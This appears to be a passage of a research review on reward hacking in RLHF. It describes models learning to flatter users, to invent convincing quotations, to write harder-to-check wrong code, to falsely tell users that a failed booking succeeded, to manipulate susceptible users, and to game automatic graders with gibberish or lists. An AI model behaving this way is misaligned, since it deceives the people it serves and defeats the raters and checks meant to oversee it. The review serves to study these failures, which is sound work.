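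That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them. As mentions rose during training with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers use some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on answers that often mention goblins becomes more likely to mention them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many such answers, and it also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unusually often.

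OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The goblin habit is hard to classify because OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human preferences, another model's judgements or something else. The cause was rater error if people choosing the more playful answer would also have picked the one with the goblin, and a faulty reward if they wouldn't have. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, which makes rater error plausible.

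The evidence about human taste is better for another verbal habit, chatbots' frequent use of words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts. The version with preference training, which for Llama means DPO, used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the version without it. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as instruction tuning, so the comparison alone doesn't show that preference training caused the difference.

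The researchers therefore tested whether people like these words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. After the researchers removed careless participants, about 4,000 choices remained, and 52.4% of them were for the abstract with more of the words.

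A preference this weak can still produce a strong habit. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that wins 52.4% of the time has a lead of about 0.096 points. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, a lead of *r* points multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

$$e^{\,r/\beta}$$

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With InstructGPT's weight of 0.02, the multiplier is about 120. If the starting policy chose between two kinds of wording and used the favoured one in 1% of its answers, the trained policy would use it in about 55%. With a weight of 0.1 the multiplier is only 2.6, and the share rises to just 2.6%. Real runs do not reach the exact optimum, but the calculation shows how a small and accurately learned preference can turn into a tic.

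This can happen without anyone misjudging a pair of answers. A rater who likes a word in one answer may be tired of it by the hundredth, but cannot express that by comparing two answers. This still counts as rater error, but more careful raters doing the same task would not fix it.

### Which hacks survive human checks

Developers often decide whether to stop a run or release a model by asking people whether the answers have got worse. Developers who do this will catch only the hacks that people dislike. This is an inference from the cases, and none of these studies set out to test it.

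Two early cases fit the idea that exploitable reward models limited RLHF. Anthropic corrected models that told mildly annoyed users to seek therapy, and OpenAI's raters disliked heavily optimized summaries of Reddit posts.

GPT-4o fits the second half of this inference well, because users liked the update in the A/B test and OpenAI released it. But a few experts who talked to the model at length noticed that something was off, which the test's results didn't reveal. The outcome therefore depended on whose opinion counted and what OpenAI asked them. It is safer to infer only that a human check lets through whatever appeals, during the test, to the people whose judgement decides the release.

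Length is a weaker test. People reject pure padding, so a human check should catch it but allow answers that are longer and somewhat more informative. That would explain why developers kept releasing models that gave longish answers but not models that rambled endlessly. Singhal and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this, since no human judge decided when to stop the runs.

Juzek and Ward's experiment offers some support. People chose the wordier abstract 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did, perhaps because the word stood out and reminded them of chatbots. This suggests that a human check would remove a conspicuous tic but let less noticeable ones through. However, the researchers spotted the difference only after collecting the data, and they say it needs further testing.

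The goblins are a less clear example. They got through because one goblin in one answer was too minor to matter, whether or not people liked it. OpenAI contrasts the habit with bugs that make an evaluation score collapse or a training metric jump. Even if people mildly disliked every goblin, the habit would be hard to detect with ordinary comparisons. In a test of 1,000 comparisons, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.6 points, so a true preference of 52% is hard to distinguish from 50%. OpenAI found the goblins by counting words across many answers. Human checks therefore also let through flaws too small to decide a comparison, even when those flaws add up across millions of conversations.

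If this is right, the hacks in released models are a biased sample of those that training produced, and the public saw flattery and goblins partly because developers had already removed worse hacks. Reward hacking in released chatbots would look mild even if reward models often led policies into worse behaviour that raters could see.

But this filter works only on behaviour that people notice. Suppose a policy falsely claims to have checked a figure. A rater believes the claim and gives the answer a good mark in training, and another person does the same before release. Human checks would pass this severe hack for the same reason they passed flattery. They can help explain why released models lack clumsy deception, but not why they would lack successful deception.

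### Mild in kind, serious in effect

Flattery may not seem mild, given what happened to some of the people who received it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

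Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after withdrawing the April update, OpenAI went back to a March version that was also sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. The model told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. OpenAI replaced it as the default only in August, with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users then complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

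These cases do not show how many crises flattery caused. Some of the people might have become ill anyway, and ChatGPT has so many users that a large number will be in crisis in any given week. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, but this figure does not show the cause. Still, a small effect on each user could add up to a lot of harm across all of ChatGPT's users, and mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be underestimating the risk.

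So the objection is right about harm, because a mild hack can hurt more people than a severe one. But in the argument over RLHF, "mild" describes what the model does. A coding model that rewrites a failing test has hacked its reward severely, even if a programmer notices at once and loses only ten minutes.

The objection also exposes a weakness in the definition, which counts a hack as mild if a reader who looks for the flaw can find it. An outsider could easily see that the recruiter's formula would not break the internet, but the recruiter could not, after long conversations with a model that kept encouraging him. Flattery can also weaken the rater's judgement. That makes it closer to tampering with the grader than padding or goblins are, although the rater still sees everything the model wrote.

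With that qualification, reward hacking did stay mild in these three cases. No model altered its own scores or lied about work it had done. The flaws were in the answers, and OpenAI could undo the worst of the flattery within days once it paid attention to those flaws. If overoptimization kept hacking mild, we would expect the hacks to come mostly from reward-model error. Padding did, but flattery came mostly from rater error. RLHF runs were therefore long enough, at least by 2025, for a policy to start exploiting people's own preferences.

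Policies trained with RLHF did learn to please raters in ways that developers didn't want, so short training runs can't have protected raters completely. But in the documented cases, policies told people what they liked to hear and didn't deceive them about what the model had done, even though successful deception would have earned a high reward and passed the same human checks. Either policies seldom learned such deception under RLHF, or they learned it and nobody noticed.

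## How easily human raters are fooled

RLHF policies seldom deceived their raters, possibly because people are harder to fool than automatic checks. The claim that people are harder to fool can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

### What "harder to fool" could mean

It could mean that raters approve fewer bad answers. Researchers can measure this by giving raters answers known to be wrong and counting how many they approve.

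Human raters could also be harder to fool in the sense that a policy has more trouble finding the wrong answers they approve. Suppose a rater accepts 40% of wrong programs, but only out of tiredness or haste, so nothing in a program predicts whether it will be accepted. Suppose also that a test suite accepts only 1% of wrong programs, those that contain expected outputs copied from the tests. The rater makes 40 times as many mistakes, but the policy can't learn to exploit them. The policy can learn to copy the expected outputs, and the test suite will then accept every program it writes.

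Or it could mean that people notice new tricks and change their standards. A rater who discovers that a policy invents quotations can start checking quotations. A fixed test suite and a frozen reward model can't adapt this way, even if the reward model was trained on human labels. In RLHF, the raters' ability to adapt affects training only when developers collect new comparisons.

Raters may have to catch most lies before honesty pays. Suppose a policy has failed at a task, and a rater would approve an honest admission of failure 20% of the time. If approval earns a reward of 1 and disapproval earns 0, falsely claiming success earns more on average unless the rater catches at least 80% of false claims. In general, lying pays when

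$$1 - c > a$$

where *c* is the share of lies the rater catches and *a* is the approval rate for honest admissions. A rater who catches two lies out of three would still be training this policy to lie.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF training, using two tasks with known correct answers.

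The first was a reading task. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

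The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task. In a pilot study, raters often judged a program by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward was a small verifier that imitated the raters' habits. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' judgements, compared with 0.63 between raters.

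The researchers then had people judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an answer came from before or after training. For the reading task, they hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork. These raters could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid both groups more for correct verdicts and had already dropped candidates who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

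| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

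The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The policies' accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. In the first run, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The raters put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times. On the programs they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the run, made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible people do not explain the result.

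The raters' comments help explain what changed. On the reading task, the policy invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented quotations and statistics looked convincing, and its arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Raters who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, raters caught the mistake in the original policy's program, which passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but missed the mistake in the trained policy's program, which passed only 26.8%.

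As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than in the runs with flawed rewards. So the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seem to have made the wrong answers more convincing.

The reading task was very hard even before training, when raters choosing between two options were wrong more than 40% of the time. They had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words and takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The experiment therefore shows how easily a policy can persuade people who don't have time to check. Wen and colleagues did not test other time limits or compare more and less skilled raters.

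The invented quotations are borderline between mild and severe hacking. Anyone can search the passage and find that a quotation isn't there, but a policy that invents one has misrepresented its evidence.

### Whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a consequence of standard RLHF, in a setup not meant to encourage deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. While re-running the experiment's code, they noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

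They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the policy. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86% to 88% of cases the passages did not.

The reward models were even worse off, because during training they saw the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. This removes the reason to be right. If the policy is right a fraction *q* of the time, and the reward model gives an average score of *t* to correct answers and *f* to wrong ones, the average reward is

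$$q\,t + (1-q)\,f$$

Improving accuracy by one percentage point raises the average score by (*t* − *f*)/100, where *t* and *f* are the average scores for right and wrong answers. If the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, *t* equals *f*, so greater accuracy adds nothing and the policy can raise its score only by making its arguments sound better.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, which required switching to a newer Llama model that handles longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. Reward rose along with accuracy, so they found no sign of reward hacking.

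To see how much the missing text mattered, they brought back the shortened passages but kept the new model and prompts. The policy then did little better than guessing, which confirms that it needed the full passage to become accurate. But it didn't meet their definition of reward hacking, which is that accuracy falls as reward rises. Changing the model and prompts was therefore enough to remove the hacking, so the missing text can't fully explain it in the original setup, contrary to their summary. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes a policy whose reward rises while it is still guessing. Such a policy may be learning to persuade, which is what Wen and colleagues had reported.

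They re-ran only one of the three setups, partly because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they did not repeat the human study. So nobody knows how often people would approve the improved policy's remaining wrong answers, which could be more convincing than before even though the policy is more accurate.

Even so, the improvement in accuracy would leave fewer wrong answers for raters to approve. In the original experiment, raters wrongly approved very roughly 22 of every 100 answers before training and 35 afterwards. If the improved policy's wrong answers were just as convincing as the original trained policy's, raters would wrongly approve about 20.

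In a reply that appeared with a version of the critique, the original researchers said that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that withholding the passage simulated realistic supervision, because a person with little time can't check a long article either. They also pointed out that common training software shortens texts, and that they had never rewarded or prompted the policy to deceive people.

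This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that can't check everything, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy. A developer who wanted correct answers would let the policy read the text. The paper also didn't make these choices clear. An appendix table lists the inputs without the passage, but the main text describes the setup as standard.

The control run complicates the critique a little, because rewarding correct answers directly did raise accuracy on the reading task. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right.

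The programming result has held up better. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics did not re-run this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

Even if the programming result is sound, it is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the policy trained against two tests rather than a model of human preferences. People who judge programs by running a few simple tests have little advantage over a verifier, since programs that fool a simple test suite can fool them too.

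### Preferring agreement to the truth

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what raters preferred in 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic collected for its early assistant. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

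The researchers then compared truthful answers with answers that agreed with a user's false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed with the user and argued for the misconception as convincingly as possible. The others corrected the user, some with an explanation and some without.

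The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers compared agreeing answers only with explained corrections. They also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

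The crowd-workers did not hold these beliefs themselves, so the agreeing answers weren't flattering them. When they chose wrongly, it was probably because they found the argument convincing. They also couldn't check facts on the internet or elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers had used a reward model to help pick each one from 4,096 attempts. But raters would face a similar comparison if a long training run made wrong answers more persuasive.

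Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could pick a truthful answer out of many persuasive false ones. They instructed a model to agree with users, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and had the Claude 2 reward model choose the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices supported the false belief. About 25% of the time, none of the samples was truthful, so even a perfect judge would have chosen a false answer. So when a truthful answer was available, the reward model missed it about two times in three.

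None of this shows that RLHF always makes models more sycophantic. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

Newer measurements also suggest that human preferences aren't the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the habit doesn't have to come from raters rewarding it.

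Most studies of sycophancy measure what the model does, not whether people are fooled by it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and criticised it for not evaluating how people perceive sycophantic answers. If a model gives in whenever a user objects, the user may find it agreeable or useless.

### Lies that simulated users rewarded

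In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did produce severe reward hacking, but with simulated users. They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and collected new ones on its latest answers. They therefore didn't have to stop early because a reward model had gone out of date, and they continued until the users' satisfaction levelled off.

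In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This hack is severe if the test is whether the assistant misrepresents the work it did. In other scenarios, the assistant learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted encouragement, to leave out the risks of something harmful a user was considering, and to agree with extreme political views.

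The policy learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although it rarely showed most of them at the start and could find them only through random variation in its answers. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful with this training.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and exclude harmful ones from training. In the booking scenario, this filter caught the assistant's lies about success, and the assistant stopped telling them. But the filter missed a subtler trick, and the assistant began to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

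This study's weakness is that the researchers decided what the users would reward. They acknowledge that one scenario, in which users who took harmful advice had a good experience, was unrealistic. We can learn little from the results about how many real people would reward such answers. But the results do show that a policy may not need many rounds to discover a lie that judges approve of. This is evidence against the idea that exploitable weaknesses in human judgment are too hard to find, at least when the same weaknesses appear in thousands of conversations.

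### Why paid raters and users differ

Williams and colleagues also tested a version of the therapy scenario in which only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation. The policy received background information on each user that hinted at whether they were susceptible. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

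A paid rater is usually safer from such targeting because the policy has no information about who will judge its answer. Suppose a manipulative answer gains one point with a susceptible judge and loses one with anyone else. If 2% of judges are susceptible and the policy can't distinguish them from the rest, the answer loses 0.96 points on average. If the policy can distinguish them and behaves normally with everyone else, it gains 0.02 points on average, so training will favour the manipulation. With anonymous raters, training would favour it only if more than half of them were susceptible. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's did, because what they write can reveal something about them.

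Paid raters usually judge someone else's conversation, so they have less reason to enjoy praise aimed at the user. Employers can also train them, check their work and tell them what to look for. Users usually rate answers for free and without instructions. Wen and colleagues point out that companies often rely on feedback from anonymous, untrained users who may spend only a minute giving it.

But users have one advantage over paid raters because they live with the consequences. The traveller whose booking failed will find out at the airport, while a rater who reads the same conversation may never know. This helps only if the developer finds out too. The traveller may have given a thumbs up weeks earlier, and training methods that reward immediate approval will already have used it.

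Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence about training on paid raters' judgements. Carroll, one of the critics, was also a lead researcher on the study of simulated users. The flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings, is likewise better evidence about users than about paid raters.

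### Whether raters can catch up

None of these experiments gave people a chance to learn from being fooled. Wen and colleagues' raters judged the policy only after training ended, Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers compared fixed answers, and the simulated users followed fixed instructions. A better test would be to show raters the invented quotations, update the reward model, retrain the policy and count the wrong approvals again. If people's strength is that they change their standards, the number should fall, unless the policy learns a new way to fool them just as quickly.

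How much raters can learn depends on how easily they can discover the truth. Checking a quotation takes seconds if the passage is at hand, and a wrong program may fail as soon as someone runs a harder test. A rater who sees only the final report will find it much harder to discover that an assistant didn't do the research it described. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers by eye may miss the same flaws.

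So there is little evidence that an individual rater with a few minutes and no help is hard to fool. Before any training against the flawed rewards, Wen and colleagues' raters approved about 30% of the wrong programs and more than 40% of the wrong reading answers. By the earlier rule, a bluff that works 30% of the time gets more reward on average than an honest admission of failure if raters would approve the admission less than 30% of the time.

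The case for human raters therefore rests mainly on their anonymity, which protects them only against tricks that work on a minority, and on their ability to change their standards, which is largely untested. Wen and colleagues tested real people on wrong answers, and Williams and colleagues tested simulated users on false reports of completed work. Neither study measured how often paid raters catch a policy that lies about what it has done, and the argument about severe hacking depends on that evidence.

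## Which explanation fits: the limit, the raters or the setting

People who have only a few minutes to judge an answer are fairly easy to fool, so something other than the raters' vigilance may have kept RLHF's hacks mild. It may have been the overoptimization limit, or perhaps a chatbot has little opportunity to tamper with anything, or the models of the time weren't capable of worse. The raters may still have helped, because they might catch a false report more often than a wrong answer.

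### The limit explanation in four premises

The claim that the limit kept hacking mild rests on four premises:

1. Policies exploit reward models early in training.
2. Developers stopped training for that reason.
3. Severe hacks take longer to learn than mild ones.
4. With longer RLHF, policies would have learned severe hacks.

There is good evidence that policies exploit reward models early, but weaker evidence that this ended the runs, since only DeepSeek reported limiting preference training to avoid reward hacking. Even if both premises are true, they only explain why the runs were short. Explaining why the hacking was mild requires the last two premises to be true as well.

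"Longer RLHF" here has to mean training with a sturdier or regularly refreshed reward model, not simply carrying on against the same one.

One of the last two premises can also be true while the other is false. A particular lie might be so rare that short runs never produce it, and raters might still give it a low score when a longer run does. Severe hacks would then need longer training to appear, but longer training would not make them common.

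Nobody seems to have defended all four premises in print. Karpathy comes closest in the passage Willison quotes, but he doesn't say that short runs prevented severe hacking.

### How an exploit could need a long run

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy actually writes. Suppose a policy has a fixed chance *p* of producing some exploit in any one answer. The chance that the exploit appears at least once in *N* answers is

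$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

For an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance, the numbers are as follows.

| Answers written in training | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 (about as many as InstructGPT) | 0.25 | 22% |
| 5 million (about as many as R1-Zero) | 5 | 99% |
| 50 million | 50 | Almost certain |

So a short run would probably never come across the exploit, while a run 200 times as long would meet it about 50 times.

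Run length makes this much difference only for moderately rare exploits. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers would turn up about 25 times even in the short run, while one that appears once in a billion would probably not turn up in any of the 50 million. The limit explanation therefore holds only if severe hacks fall between these extremes, with padding and flattery at the common end.

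Assuming a fixed chance leaves out several things. Once an exploit earns a reward, training makes it more likely, so later appearances come faster than the table suggests. A single appearance may also have no lasting effect, since one answer contributes only a small part of one update. The chance can change before the exploit first appears, because training on other answers changes the policy too. It also depends on the model. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent models that reason about how they will be evaluated, instead of finding hacks by accident. For such a model, the number of random attempts matters much less.

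Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how long a policy takes to find an exploit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a language model as the judge, and planted a flaw by having a second judge add 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a particular feature. The feature was either certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They tried each feature on both instruction-following tasks and health questions.

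Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the policy to find in the steps available, but they didn't extend those runs to check.

When a feature took off depended on how often it accompanied good work. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps as the odds of the feature in successful answers divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones. Three features with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 took off by step 116. One with a ratio of 0.86 took off at step 301, and two with ratios below 0.6 took off only after step 450. This is likely because a policy that learns to write better answers also picks up whatever tends to accompany them.

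The experiment had only six runs, and every planted feature was mild, but it supports the idea that some exploits need more training than others. It also suggests which severe hacks would take longest to learn. When a model says it has checked its work, it often has, so ordinary training could make such claims more common well before any of them are false. Tampering with a grader rarely accompanies honest success, so a policy should take longer to learn it.

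The limit explanation, that short training runs kept reward hacking mild, doesn't fit either tampering or false reports well. Tampering with the grader is the hack that most plausibly needs a long run, but a chatbot that only writes replies can't do it however long it trains. A chatbot can make false reports, but it may not need a long run to learn to. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned within a few rounds of training to tell simulated users that a failed booking had succeeded.

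### The rivals and their predictions

Reward hacking may instead have stayed mild because human raters are harder to fool than automatic checks, because a model writing a chat reply has no grader to tamper with, or because earlier models were less capable. Each of these explanations, like the limit explanation, predicts that severe hacking will appear when one particular thing changes and everything else stays the same.

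| Change | If the limit kept hacking mild | If the raters did | If the chat setting did | If low capability did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer RLHF with a refreshed reward model | Severe hacks appear | More polish and flattery, few severe hacks | No tampering | Few severe hacks |
| An automatic check replaces the human-trained reward model | Little change | Severe hacks appear | No tampering | Few severe hacks |
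| The model gets tools and access to its tests | Little change | Little change if raters see what the model did | Tampering appears | Few severe hacks |
| A more capable model | Little change | Little change | No tampering | Severe hacks appear |

More than one explanation may be true. For example, tools may lead to tampering only when a model is capable enough to use them that way.

The chat setting can explain the absence of only half of what counts as severe reward hacking. A chatbot without tools can't edit a test, but it can claim to have consulted three sources when it consulted none, though it has less work to lie about than an agent that has spent an hour on a programming project.

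Some authors support the setting and capability explanations. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts hacks by the part of the system they exploit. It lists RLHF as a typical setting for verbosity and flattery, and programming agents for rewritten tests and manipulated tools. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Lambert writes that overoptimization takes a different form in older reinforcement learning, in RLHF and in reasoning models. Both sources describe where hacks occur but don't test why.

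*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues for two causes. The first is heavier reinforcement learning, which may teach models to persist and to think about how they are evaluated. The second is greater capability, since many of the hacks it lists would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. The first cause resembles the third premise of the limit explanation, but the essay makes the point about reinforcement learning in general and doesn't argue that longer RLHF would have had the same result.

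No one clearly defends the claim that raters are harder to fool. In a footnote, Cotra prefers including human feedback to relying on automated rewards alone, but that is a much weaker claim.

### Longer training against learned graders

If more optimization is enough to produce severe hacks, they should appear when developers train past the limit. Two groups have trained past it using language models as graders.

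In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, or list of marking criteria, and a grader decided which criteria an answer met. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models judged the same answers without affecting the training. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

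Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to meet according to its grader. They calculated how many of these, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader in training | Medical: new credit that the panel rejected | Science: new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

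On a separate health benchmark, the medical policy trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the smallest policy did, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference.

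The researchers also sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the grader made. It either accepted an answer that covered only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that was only roughly on topic. The proportions of these mistakes barely changed during training, even as the policy exploited the grader more and more.

This is evidence against the idea that hacks naturally become more severe as training continues, but it isn't decisive. The categories describe the grader's mistakes, not the policy's conduct, so an answer could go from vague to outright invented while the mistake stayed in the same category. The evidence is also limited because the policy had no tools and no work to report on beyond the answer itself.

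Training against the strong grader still caused problems. Judges with the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but the same kind of judge without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate. A grader that applies its instructions well can therefore withstand more training and still teach a policy the wrong thing, much as a perfect model of the raters' preferences would. However, the flaws were in the answers, where a reader could find them.

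Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, saw a more dramatic failure in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with known answers. A set of rules first checked each answer against the correct one. The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones, often because of an unfamiliar format, so a small language model rechecked every answer the rules had rejected.

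With an off-the-shelf model as this second checker, training went well, and the policy's average test score was about three points higher than with rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the checker, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply with no matching improvement under GPT-4o's grading, which the researchers used as the standard of truth. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted. Its test scores fell, and training eventually collapsed.

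Fine-tuning had made the checker easier to fool. One type of trick, a misleading opening phrase, worked 35% of the time, up from 22% before fine-tuning. A developer who chose between the two versions by their accuracy on ordinary answers would have picked the fine-tuned one.

Here, more optimization led to nonsense that any rater would immediately reject. Once gibberish earns the maximum reward, learning to deceive can't increase a policy's reward. The result supports the premise that policies exploit learned reward models early, and it shows why extra training against a fixed reward model can't replace extra training with a good one.

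Both experiments were fairly short, running for hundreds of steps like InstructGPT's 500, although the batches differ too much for a close comparison. Neither trained its grader on human judgements. They show what happens just past the limit of a flawed grader, but premise four is about what would happen if developers moved that limit much further out.

### Automatic checks without tools

Replacing the reward model with an automatic check takes the raters out of training. If the model still has no tools, any severe hacking that follows can't be due to new opportunities for tampering.

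*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. The model is given a description of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The check only tests whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing which trains go east instead of finding a rule.

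To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and tested the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list of names doesn't.

Models trained with automatic checks, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, sometimes submitted lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as not trained this way, never did. GPT-5-mini submitted none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the difficulty levels.

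The groups of models differ in more than their training, and the developers of the closed models don't publish the details. So Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with Olmo 3's method, changing only the check. With the lenient check, a gap between the lenient and strict scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the strict check it stayed near zero.

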